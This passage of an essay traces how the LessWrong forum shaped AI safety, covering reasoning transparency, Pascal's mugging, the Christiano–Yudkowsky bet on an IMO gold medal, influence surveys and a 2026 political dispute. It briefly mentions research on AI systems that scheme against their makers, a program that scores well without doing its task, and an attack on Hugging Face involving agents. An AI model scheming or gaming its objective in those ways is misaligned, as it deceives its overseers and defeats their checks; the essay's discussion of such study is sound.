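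Ten years later, Muehlhauser (2017) turned a similar concern into advice for analysts in "Reasoning Transparency". He wanted readers to be able to answer one question about any report, which was how far it should change their minds. He made three main requests of authors:

- Begin with a summary of the main conclusions, and link each one to the section that argues for it.
- Say which evidence mattered most. Muehlhauser criticised his own report on carbohydrates and obesity because it didn't make clear that he had relied chiefly on randomised trials.
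- Say how confident you are in each major claim and what supports it. The support might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, an expert's opinion or only a vague impression.

He also recommended page numbers, quotations, data, computer code and notes from interviews, where the author has time to provide them.

Some of his examples are unusually frank. He guessed that a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, but warned that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In his report on consciousness, he told readers that he had held his four main assumptions before he started, which is the kind of information the arguer in Yudkowsky's story hides. Readers therefore had less reason to treat his continued belief in those assumptions as a result of the investigation.

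Muehlhauser thought many scientific papers don't indicate how confident their authors are in each claim, and that some cite a whole book without a page number. Admitting that a claim has weak support doesn't make the support any stronger, however, and authors don't always know why they believe something, as Muehlhauser acknowledged about his own probabilities for animals.

GiveWell is at least as likely a source for this habit as the forum. Muehlhauser's model of thoroughness was GiveWell's review of a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which has 125 endnotes and a list of unanswered questions. According to Coefficient Giving's *Challenges of transparency*, GiveWell's founders made openness a core value because they wondered why large foundations wrote so little about their decisions. They started GiveWell in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. Muehlhauser also had scholarly leanings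 of his own, and in 2011 he was already urging forum members to read the existing research on a subject before theorising about it.

Open Philanthropy did not keep to GiveWell's standard of near-complete disclosure. Coefficient Giving's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* explains that this standard suited GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but was the wrong goal for an organisation whose main job was to give money away well. The distinction is reasonable, but it also means that outsiders can't check many of the decisions that shaped AI safety against the standard in Muehlhauser's guide.

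### Research in public

Dai and his readers developed updateless decision theory in posts and comments. In 2018 the team that runs LessWrong opened a separate site for this kind of work, the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and members can copy useful comments to the Forum. One of the Forum's first series collected Christiano's writing on amplification.

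Authors get answers quickly this way. Yudkowsky replied to Dai's 2009 proposal within six days, while the paper on races between AI teams took about three years to go from a technical report to a journal. Readers can also see the objections and how the author responded. When Christiano explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) how much a forecast should affect his reputation, a commenter said the adjustment was far too large. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote with a warning. An anonymous reviewer might have caught the same mistake, but few readers would have learned of it.

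Peer review has the advantage that somebody is responsible for checking. An editor chooses reviewers who know the subject, and the author has to satisfy them before publication. On a forum, a difficult proof may get many votes without anyone reading it carefully. Most voters are also likely to share the author's assumptions about AI, so they may never raise an objection that an outsider would. A newcomer may also have to piece together a theory from years of scattered comments, which was Dai's own complaint about timeless decision theory.

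Several of the seven have used both posts and papers. Christiano argued for amplification in posts but published the experiments on human feedback as a conference paper, as Armstrong did with his result on inferring preferences. Experiments need the detailed reporting that a paper requires, while few journals publish half-formed ideas about future machines.

Other communities were already working in public. Physicists had shared drafts online since 1991. In January 2009, a month before LessWrong opened, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help prove a theorem in the comments, and they succeeded within weeks. The most likely source of Dai's habit is the Cypherpunks mailing list.

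### Large stakes and small probabilities

The fourth habit is to follow an argument to a strange conclusion if enough depends on it. The reasoning uses expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it.

With 8 billion people alive, a $1 million project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125 each. A very good health charity might need $5,000 to save one life. If future generations count as well, the project looks better still. Bostrom argued more generally in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should in practice concentrate on reducing existential risk. When Karnofsky tried such arguments on friends, they typically found them "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

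Yudkowsky himself described how expected-value reasoning can go wrong. In a 2007 post he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people. He called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. If the stranger threatens to kill 10³⁰ people and you think there is a one in 10²⁴ chance that he will, paying him saves a million lives on average. If you doubt him more, he can name a larger number. A rule that lets anyone take your money this way must contain a mistake, but Yudkowsky did not claim to know what it was.

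Hanson suggested that because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of 10³⁰ others, the chance that you are one of them should shrink as the number grows. If it shrinks in proportion, the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

In 2011, Karnofsky argued that we should combine estimates of a project's value with what we know about projects in general, and give an estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. Suppose projects typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and someone estimates that a new one does 1,000, give or take 1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the estimate gets a weight of 1 in 1,000,001, and the best guess is about 1.001 units. If the estimate were accurate to within 10, the best guess would be about 11. So a very uncertain claim of enormous benefit should barely change our best guess. But this result depends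 on the bell curve, which practically rules out projects thousands of times better than average. Karnofsky later became more open to such projects, partly because he found more big successes in the history of philanthropy than he had expected.

Karnofsky also changed his mind about who was using the bad argument. Most Singularity Institute supporters he had met said its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. The institute itself had consistently rejected that reasoning. After more conversations, he found that key staff there and at Bostrom's institute expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1%, and sometimes at least 10%.

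This answers the objection only in part. A 10% chance of disaster is nothing like Pascal's mugging, and most people would want somebody to work on it. But the chance that one particular donation prevents the disaster may still be tiny, and it is much harder to estimate. Voters face small odds too, but they can estimate them from how often elections are close.

The seven could have learned most of this from philosophers. Utilitarians had long argued that we should do the most good we can, even when the conclusion is uncomfortable. Peter Singer wrote in 1972 that people in rich countries should give away far more than they do, and many effective altruists started with him. Yudkowsky's post gave forum readers a name for the weakness in the reasoning, and the name was useful to critics too.

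### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the speed of progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano shared these habits, yet they argued for years about whether AI would overtake people suddenly or gradually. They returned to the subject with Cotra in long written conversations in late 2021, and Shulman was among those who joined in. Their long disagreement is some reason to doubt that the habits reliably led people to the truth, because two people who shared them should then eventually agree.

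Christiano expected the world economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than today, so people would see the change coming. He reasoned that when many companies compete to build something valuable, somebody builds a slightly worse version first.

Yudkowsky thought AI might change little about the economy until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful. One of his examples was human evolution, since human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for the ability to produce technology, whereas AI companies work hard on whatever is useful and so make the easy gains early.

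Their colleague Rob Bensinger asked why a history of small innovations should count against a large one. If a much better algorithm is within reach, the size of earlier improvements doesn't change that. That is true, but Christiano's claim was about what people would find on the way to it. The answer matters for planning. "AI 2027," for example, describes a scenario that depends on a steep acceleration.

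Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run and the four-year doubling of world output. Christiano was willing to bet on the doubling, but on Yudkowsky's view, he could hardly win that bet before the world ended. Double crux works best when two people can look up the fact they disagree about, but these two would have learned most of the answers too late.

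Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking through ten past contests and finding that four correct solutions were sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

| Result at an IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
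|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Under 8% | Over 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| Bronze or silver at best | About 20%, a rough guess | No forecast | A silver-level score in 2024, over the time limit |
| Solving the hardest problem | Under 4% | No forecast | No |

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* announced that the company's systems had solved four of the 2024 problems, including the sixth, which very few contestants solved. The systems took up to three days, and experts had to translate the questions into a formal language. The result still didn't contradict Christiano's forecast, because under his rule the third problem counted as the hardest that year, and the systems failed to solve it.

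In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that it worked in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session. The IMO's graders confirmed the answers but did not check the system that produced them. OpenAI claimed the same score. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI used a general-purpose model with no tools or internet access. Readers had set up a prediction market on the question, and a commenter under Christiano's post reported that it resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result.

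Yudkowsky won narrowly. He had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who had trusted the two equally, and who took the forecasts as a fair test of their views, should then have favoured Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the same reader should have favoured Christiano by only about 52% to 48%. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, so even these shifts are probably too large. Both considered the event unlikely. One commenter had said 30% in 2022, and another thought most people in deep learning would give it more than 16%.

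Christiano had written down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also warned that it would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem-proving programs and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

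Even the mathematical achievement may have been smaller than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five solved problems were rated 25 or below, and in May Google's model had already solved one rated 30. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. The contest therefore had almost no problems in the range that would have revealed a new ability. Epoch AI credited the models with reliability, since they produced five complete proofs with only one submission each.

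The progress that led to the gold-medal result doesn't settle the argument either. In early 2022 OpenAI had a program that could solve two old olympiad problems. Google's systems solved four new ones in 2024, and models from two companies each solved five in 2025. These are the kind of intermediate steps Christiano expects, though they came faster than he predicted. On the other side, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that the 2025 result came from recently developed techniques and surprised many people inside the company.

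After the market closed, one reader admitted losing track of which theories had led to the disagreement. The two men had published probabilities, explained their reasons and answered objections in public, and each could say fairly precisely where the other went wrong. They still disagreed because they had started with different views of which past events resemble the arrival of powerful AI.

### The plan to build Friendly AI

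Some habits of thought from the early forum did not survive. The Singularity Institute was founded to create a Friendly AI itself. Karnofsky recalled that some years later its staff still thought they might build human-level AI well before anyone else. He took this as a sign that they misjudged their own abilities.

The plan was less strange if progress came suddenly. If powerful AI depended on a few deep insights, a small group might beat much richer rivals, and the winner's choice of goals would matter more than anything else. In 2008, Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead. Deep learning made the plan harder, because the leading models need computing power that costs far more than any research nonprofit can raise.

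None of the seven now works on such a project, and MIRI's aim has changed greatly. By 2024 it had made public communication and policy its priorities, and it now wants governments to agree to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI.

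## How much the forum caused, and the case against its influence

Most of the seven writers posted on LessWrong before they took the jobs they are known for, but that doesn't show that the forum led them there. In 2009 someone worried about AI had few places to discuss it, so the forum may have gathered people who would have entered the field anyway. Dai, Shulman and Salamon were all interested in the subject before LessWrong opened. Muehlhauser is the clearest case for the forum's influence, because he had no record in AI before he joined.

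The best test would compare forum readers with similar people who never found the site. The available evidence is weaker, consisting mainly of people's own accounts of what influenced them and researchers' descriptions of the field.

### What people said had influenced them

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on long-term risks or were interested in doing so. Its advisers recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, most of whom had come to their attention since mid-2017. Many worked on AI, and others on biological threats or on building up effective altruism. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, reports that they invited 242 people and 217 took part. Each received $200 for answering the questions, which Rose guesses took about three hours.

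Respondents first named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion sites. A rating added 1, 3 or 10 points depending on how much the item had helped, or subtracted the same number if it had hindered them.

The items that did well on nearly every measure were the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others. According to Open Philanthropy, no item received more than 10% of the points. The survey listed LessWrong before and after its 2017 relaunch as separate items, with instructions not to count Yudkowsky's writings under either.

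Rose found that about 4% of respondents first came across these ideas in a class at school or university, and fewer did through Alexander's blog, *Slate Star Codex*. About 36% of first contacts involved someone the respondent knew personally, but no single person introduced more than two respondents.

These results probably understate the forum's influence. Most of the reported influences date from 2015 to 2018, when activity on LessWrong was far below its peak. Respondents also tended to credit the last step that brought them in. A student who joins a university group because its organiser once read LessWrong will probably name the group. CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute are also listed as separate influences, although forum members helped build CFAR and worked at the institute.

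Other features of the survey may overstate the influence of everything on the list. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked at organisations that the respondents then rated. Answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. It ranked first or second when respondents saw its name in a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. About half of the influences they named unprompted, such as a supportive family, had no clear connection to effective altruism or the forum.

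The survey also recorded very little about people who had considered this work and decided against it. Ten of the 34 items came from the forum's wider circle, and on average these drew more negative reactions than the rest. A reader who disliked LessWrong enough to leave the subject would not have received an invitation.

### How researchers have described the field

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums and career advice, its forecasting, its safety research, and its prize competitions. Each of these activities helps the group recruit members and develop ideas. A student might find the subject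 on a forum, get career advice from a charity in the same network, and later post research on the same forum.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes itself as an ethnography, a study based on observing a group's customs. It highlights the group's reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that its members will come to think alike. Such a study can show that forums help hold the field together, but not what the field would have looked like without them.

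For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 terms used in AI safety and 102 used in AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased software. They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a term but were about something else, which left 6,442. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, significantly more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

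This is good evidence that the field is inward-looking, but it doesn't measure LessWrong's influence. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, so their data omits much of the forum's own research. Specialists in most subjects also write mainly with one another. Of the authors they analysed, 51% had used terms from both fields, so the two fields are less divided than the figure for collaborations suggests.

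The field's problems are also older than the community now working on them. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) traces alignment to mid-twentieth-century control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines on course, but notes that most people who now work on it belong to one community concerned with existential risk. The forum could therefore have supplied many of the field's researchers without originating the problem they study.

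### Whether the founders were good or lucky

Forum members have argued about this among themselves. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought the early writers had been lucky to be so much more right about AI than academics were, but he later concluded that they had been skilled. In a discussion on LessWrong, he named 11 people as founders of the field: Yudkowsky, Vassar, Salamon, Shulman, Alexander, Karnofsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Dai, Shane Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind) and Geoff Anders (the founder of the research group Leverage). He placed Christiano in the next wave, those who joined or supported the founders before about 2015.

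Ngo warned that the list rested on impressions and gossip. The people on it also disagreed with each other, since Hanson and Karnofsky both argued publicly against Yudkowsky's views.

His main evidence was that he still had his most insightful conversations with people who had been there from the start. He thought Yudkowsky was still the person most able to make the public take alignment seriously, and Alexander still the best blogger on the subject. But he also suggested a less flattering explanation, that founders look brilliant because everyone else works within ideas the founders chose.

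One commenter replied that social contagion explains much of the pattern. The commenter had attended a college where about a dozen students from 2017 to 2020 now work full-time on AI safety, far more than at other colleges of the same university. It is more likely that a few of them persuaded their friends than that so many students at one college reached their conclusions independently. The commenter acknowledged that this might be less true of people who had joined earlier. One college is also weak evidence about the founders, most of whom had no such group to follow.

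It is hard to tell skill from luck when there has been one main success. Enthusiasts also backed cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the two fields in Muehlhauser's study that hardly grew. If small groups of enthusiasts back enough unusual technologies, one group will turn out to have been early, whether or not its members reasoned better. We could learn more from the LessWrong writers' records on other questions. Another commenter claimed that people who took AI risk seriously had also taken COVID-19 seriously in February 2020, but gave no figures.

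Dai asked why the task had fallen to "a bunch of kids/students". Vernor Vinge, a professor of computer science, had set out many of the main ideas in a 1993 essay, but as far as Dai knew, Vinge had never joined the mailing lists or contacted anyone in AI safety. Ngo replied that young people and outsiders usually start new fields because older researchers have more to lose. Dai pointed out that established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation, though he granted that these subjects were narrower and more mathematical.

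Dai suspected that founding the field took a rare combination of circumstances. If he is right, the field might well have started later without this group. But that would not show that the group's early conclusions were correct, and one participant thought much of Yudkowsky's view looked overconfident and probably wrong.

### Routes that did not start on the forum

People had warned about machines escaping human control long before LessWrong existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 of the approaching "catastrophe" of "the dominance of the machine". I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Neither warning led to a field of research, so having the idea early was not enough to create one.

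Bostrom is the strongest example of a separate route. He had published the paperclip example and opened his Oxford institute years before LessWrong existed. He knew Yudkowsky's circle, but he didn't need the forum to find the subject or an audience. The reception of his *Superintelligence* also helped change Karnofsky's mind.

Stuart Russell already had an established reputation in AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits him and Bostrom with bringing alignment to mainstream machine-learning researchers. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. He knew of Bostrom's and MIRI's work but approached the problem differently.

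Some machine-learning researchers also came to AI safety independently of the forum. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, translated general worries about AI into problems they could study with existing systems, such as a program that finds a way to score well without doing its task. Dario Amodei co-wrote it, but so did Christiano and Steinhardt, both forum regulars. Another researcher, who later worked at OpenAI, started on safety before reading *Superintelligence* and disliked MIRI's approach, but he then spent months talking with Christiano and learned a great deal from people already in the field. By 2016 these routes into the field had overlapped so much that nobody can cleanly separate the forum's influence.

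Without LessWrong, the field would probably still exist, but it might be younger and smaller. In that case, the forum gave the field something like a head start, and its value depends on the work people did with the extra time. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted that MIRI's early mathematics would help. Christiano thinks others would soon have developed RLHF, which limits both his credit and his blame for its effects.

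The forum may also have slowed the field. Naomi Saphra, who studies how neural networks work, told Transformer that academics were suspicious, as they would be of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. If university researchers avoided alignment partly because of who was promoting it, they might have taken it up sooner from someone else. But few had taken it up in the decades after Wiener's warning.

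Counting successful regulars can't settle the question either. Alexander's 2011 reader survey had 1,090 respondents. If, as an illustration, 50 of them later worked on AI safety, about 20 did something else for every one who joined. Salamon estimates that about twenty people worked on AI risk in 2008, so 50 recruits would have more than tripled the field. The forum could therefore have greatly affected the field even if it made little difference to most readers. But even a true count would include people who came to the forum because they already wanted to do this work.

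### Criticism from inside

In November 2025 Dai argued on LessWrong that some safety research may do harm by succeeding. He distinguished problems that company leaders and officials can easily understand from those that are obscure to them. Leaders will probably hold back a system with an obvious fault, but they may release one with an obscure fault because they don't see anything wrong with it.

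Suppose a company won't release a medical chatbot until it stops inventing doses. Researchers fix this in six months, and the company releases the chatbot. But it also gives persuasive moral advice that is subtly wrong, and nobody in charge has thought about what will happen when millions of people follow it. Fixing the doses left six months less to work on the moral advice, a problem the company was not going to delay the release for.

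Dai concluded that researchers should put more effort into the obscure problems, or into making them clear to the people who decide. This is a new form of his old dispute with Christiano about AI and philosophy. The argument is strongest if an obvious fault is the only thing delaying a release. If the company would have released the chatbot anyway, fixing the doses simply prevents harm. Work on visible faults can also produce methods that help with hidden ones, which was part of Christiano's case for RLHF.

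Vassar, the Singularity Institute's former president, has attacked his old colleagues' motives. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he called campaigners for a pause in AI development "definitely bad" people, though he objected less to the idea of a pause. He claimed that everybody who calls for international cooperation on AI knows that it makes human survival less likely, and he blamed weakness and cowardice for attempts to make AI a political issue. According to Shapira, Vassar nonetheless puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percent.

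Ngo considers Vassar the best thinker on what the field got wrong, which is a reason to consider his criticism. But Vassar can't observe what other people privately believe. Christiano has explained at length why he thinks international agreements would reduce the risk. Christiano may be mistaken, but that would be a different fault from the one Vassar alleges.

### Criticism of a narrow circle

A more common complaint, from inside and outside the field, is that too few people shaped its assumptions. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers who share funders, offices, homes and sometimes partners. These ties complicate grantmaking but save time, since someone hiring a friend of a friend already knows what that person can do. The head of one safety organisation said that three months at the frontier of AI was like three years elsewhere, so waiting for a conference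 to review a paper seemed too slow.

The drawback is that researchers may miss what outsiders already know. Academics who study language software complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, keep rediscovering existing methods. Other critics compare research on AI systems that scheme against their makers to the ape language experiments of fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the apes did. These critics want stricter tests because they think scheming deserves serious study.

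One participant in an EA Forum discussion suggested that if people have to read the same few authors to be taken seriously, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Others replied that many leading researchers know Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's views and accept only parts of them. Christiano's long disagreement with Yudkowsky supports this reply, but two people can disagree about how fast AI will improve and still share an assumption that neither questions.

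### The charge that the community started the companies

Some critics say that people who feared powerful AI helped create the companies now building it. The links are real but differ from company to company.

The link to DeepMind is its early funding. DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's summit in 2010 and met Thiel through it. His venture capital firm became one of DeepMind's first large investors. Tallinn also invested early, and both men had donated to the institute. The institute's conference and donors helped DeepMind get started, but this isn't evidence that LessWrong's posts did. The founders might also have found money elsewhere, since Google valued the company enough to buy it in 2014.

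The case for the forum's influence on OpenAI rests on the founders' motives. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an article from the news agency AFP, Elon Musk helped create the company in 2015 to guard against the danger he saw in AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that Altman drew inspiration from the same "doomer" writing that now motivates the company's opponents. However, people had been making similar warnings since Wiener, so a founder's fear of AI need not have come from the forum.

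Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that donors from the movement financed the company's start and that many of its co-founders have links to it. One early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

If fear of AI led even one of these companies to start a year or two earlier, that may have mattered more than much of the safety research. Critics have to show that rivals would not have done the same work without them. That is difficult, because Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and other companies could use it. The community's defenders have to show that these companies behave better than those rivals would have, but neither side can observe what the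 rivals would have done.

### The political dispute of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. By 15 September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) was reporting that senior figures in the Trump administration had begun attacking effective altruism. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast the movement's members as the enemy. Yáñez-Richards reported that official Defense Department accounts posted slogans that set Americanism against effective altruism.

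A memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. The author claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of its network. The memo also listed causes likely to offend conservatives, such as veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect them to Amodei.

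Some of the ties are well documented. Amodei once shared a home with Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela Amodei, and advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 grant to MIRI. Both Amodeis have said they don't identify with effective altruism, and an early Anthropic employee, Amanda Askell, has said it is "not a theme" of the company. These statements don't contradict the ties, because someone can have friends and funders in a movement without belonging to it. The claim that Amodei helped found the movement is weaker, because The Standard credits its early organisations to other people, including Karnofsky and the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

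The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the more serious accusation that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown and had used the July attack on Hugging Face to promote it. The Review listed many relationships and dates but printed no reply from the people it named.

| What the newspaper documents | What it infers | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of Congress who had received donations from Anthropic introduced bills on 23 July, two days after the companies disclosed the attack | The network influenced Congress | The attack was major news, and one of the bills was an amended version of an earlier one |
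| Two nonprofits with ties to effective altruism supported an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July | The network organised the employees' protest | The nonprofits helped openly, and the employees may have agreed with the letter |
| METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, have founders and donors from effective altruism | Their report prepared the ground for a slowdown | Few groups can do such work, and most of them share donors |
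| *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, 18 minutes before he posted his warning online | The network planned a media campaign | Coxon gave the interview in advance, as people often do |

The friendships, marriages and shared donors among these people are weak evidence that they coordinated. The field grew from a few dozen people who knew one another, so we would expect nearly all of the same ties even if they hadn't. The timing of Coxon's interview is better evidence, but it only suggests that somebody had planned his publicity. To support the claim that the groups coordinated, the newspaper would need something like messages in which they agreed on a plan.

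The ties raise a fair question about independence. METR began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, is married to him. Readers may reasonably want a second investigation by someone outside the circle, though the ties are not evidence that the first was dishonest.

Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration replied that it was trying to distract from growing public concern about AI. Mowshowitz called the attacks ad hominem. He has an interest in the dispute, since he helps distribute grants in the same field.

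Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog *Noahpinion*, thinks the administration has picked the wrong group. He says the people most worried about AI are the rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, whose ideas descend from the Extropians of the 1990s. Effective altruists joined the discussion after the basic ideas were in place. The dates support him, because the Singularity Institute is seven years older than GiveWell, which began by evaluating ordinary charities. But effective altruists later supplied much of the money, so Smith is more convincing on where the ideas came from than on who spread them.

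Criticism has also come from people who dislike the administration. A writer for Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, found the popular versions of effective altruism and rationalism absurd and was troubled that so many people who warn about AI hold them. The writer added that this does not make AI safe. But if a hundred researchers learned the argument from the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. The attack on Hugging Face is a different kind of evidence, because investigators can check what the agents did, whatever they think of LessWrong.
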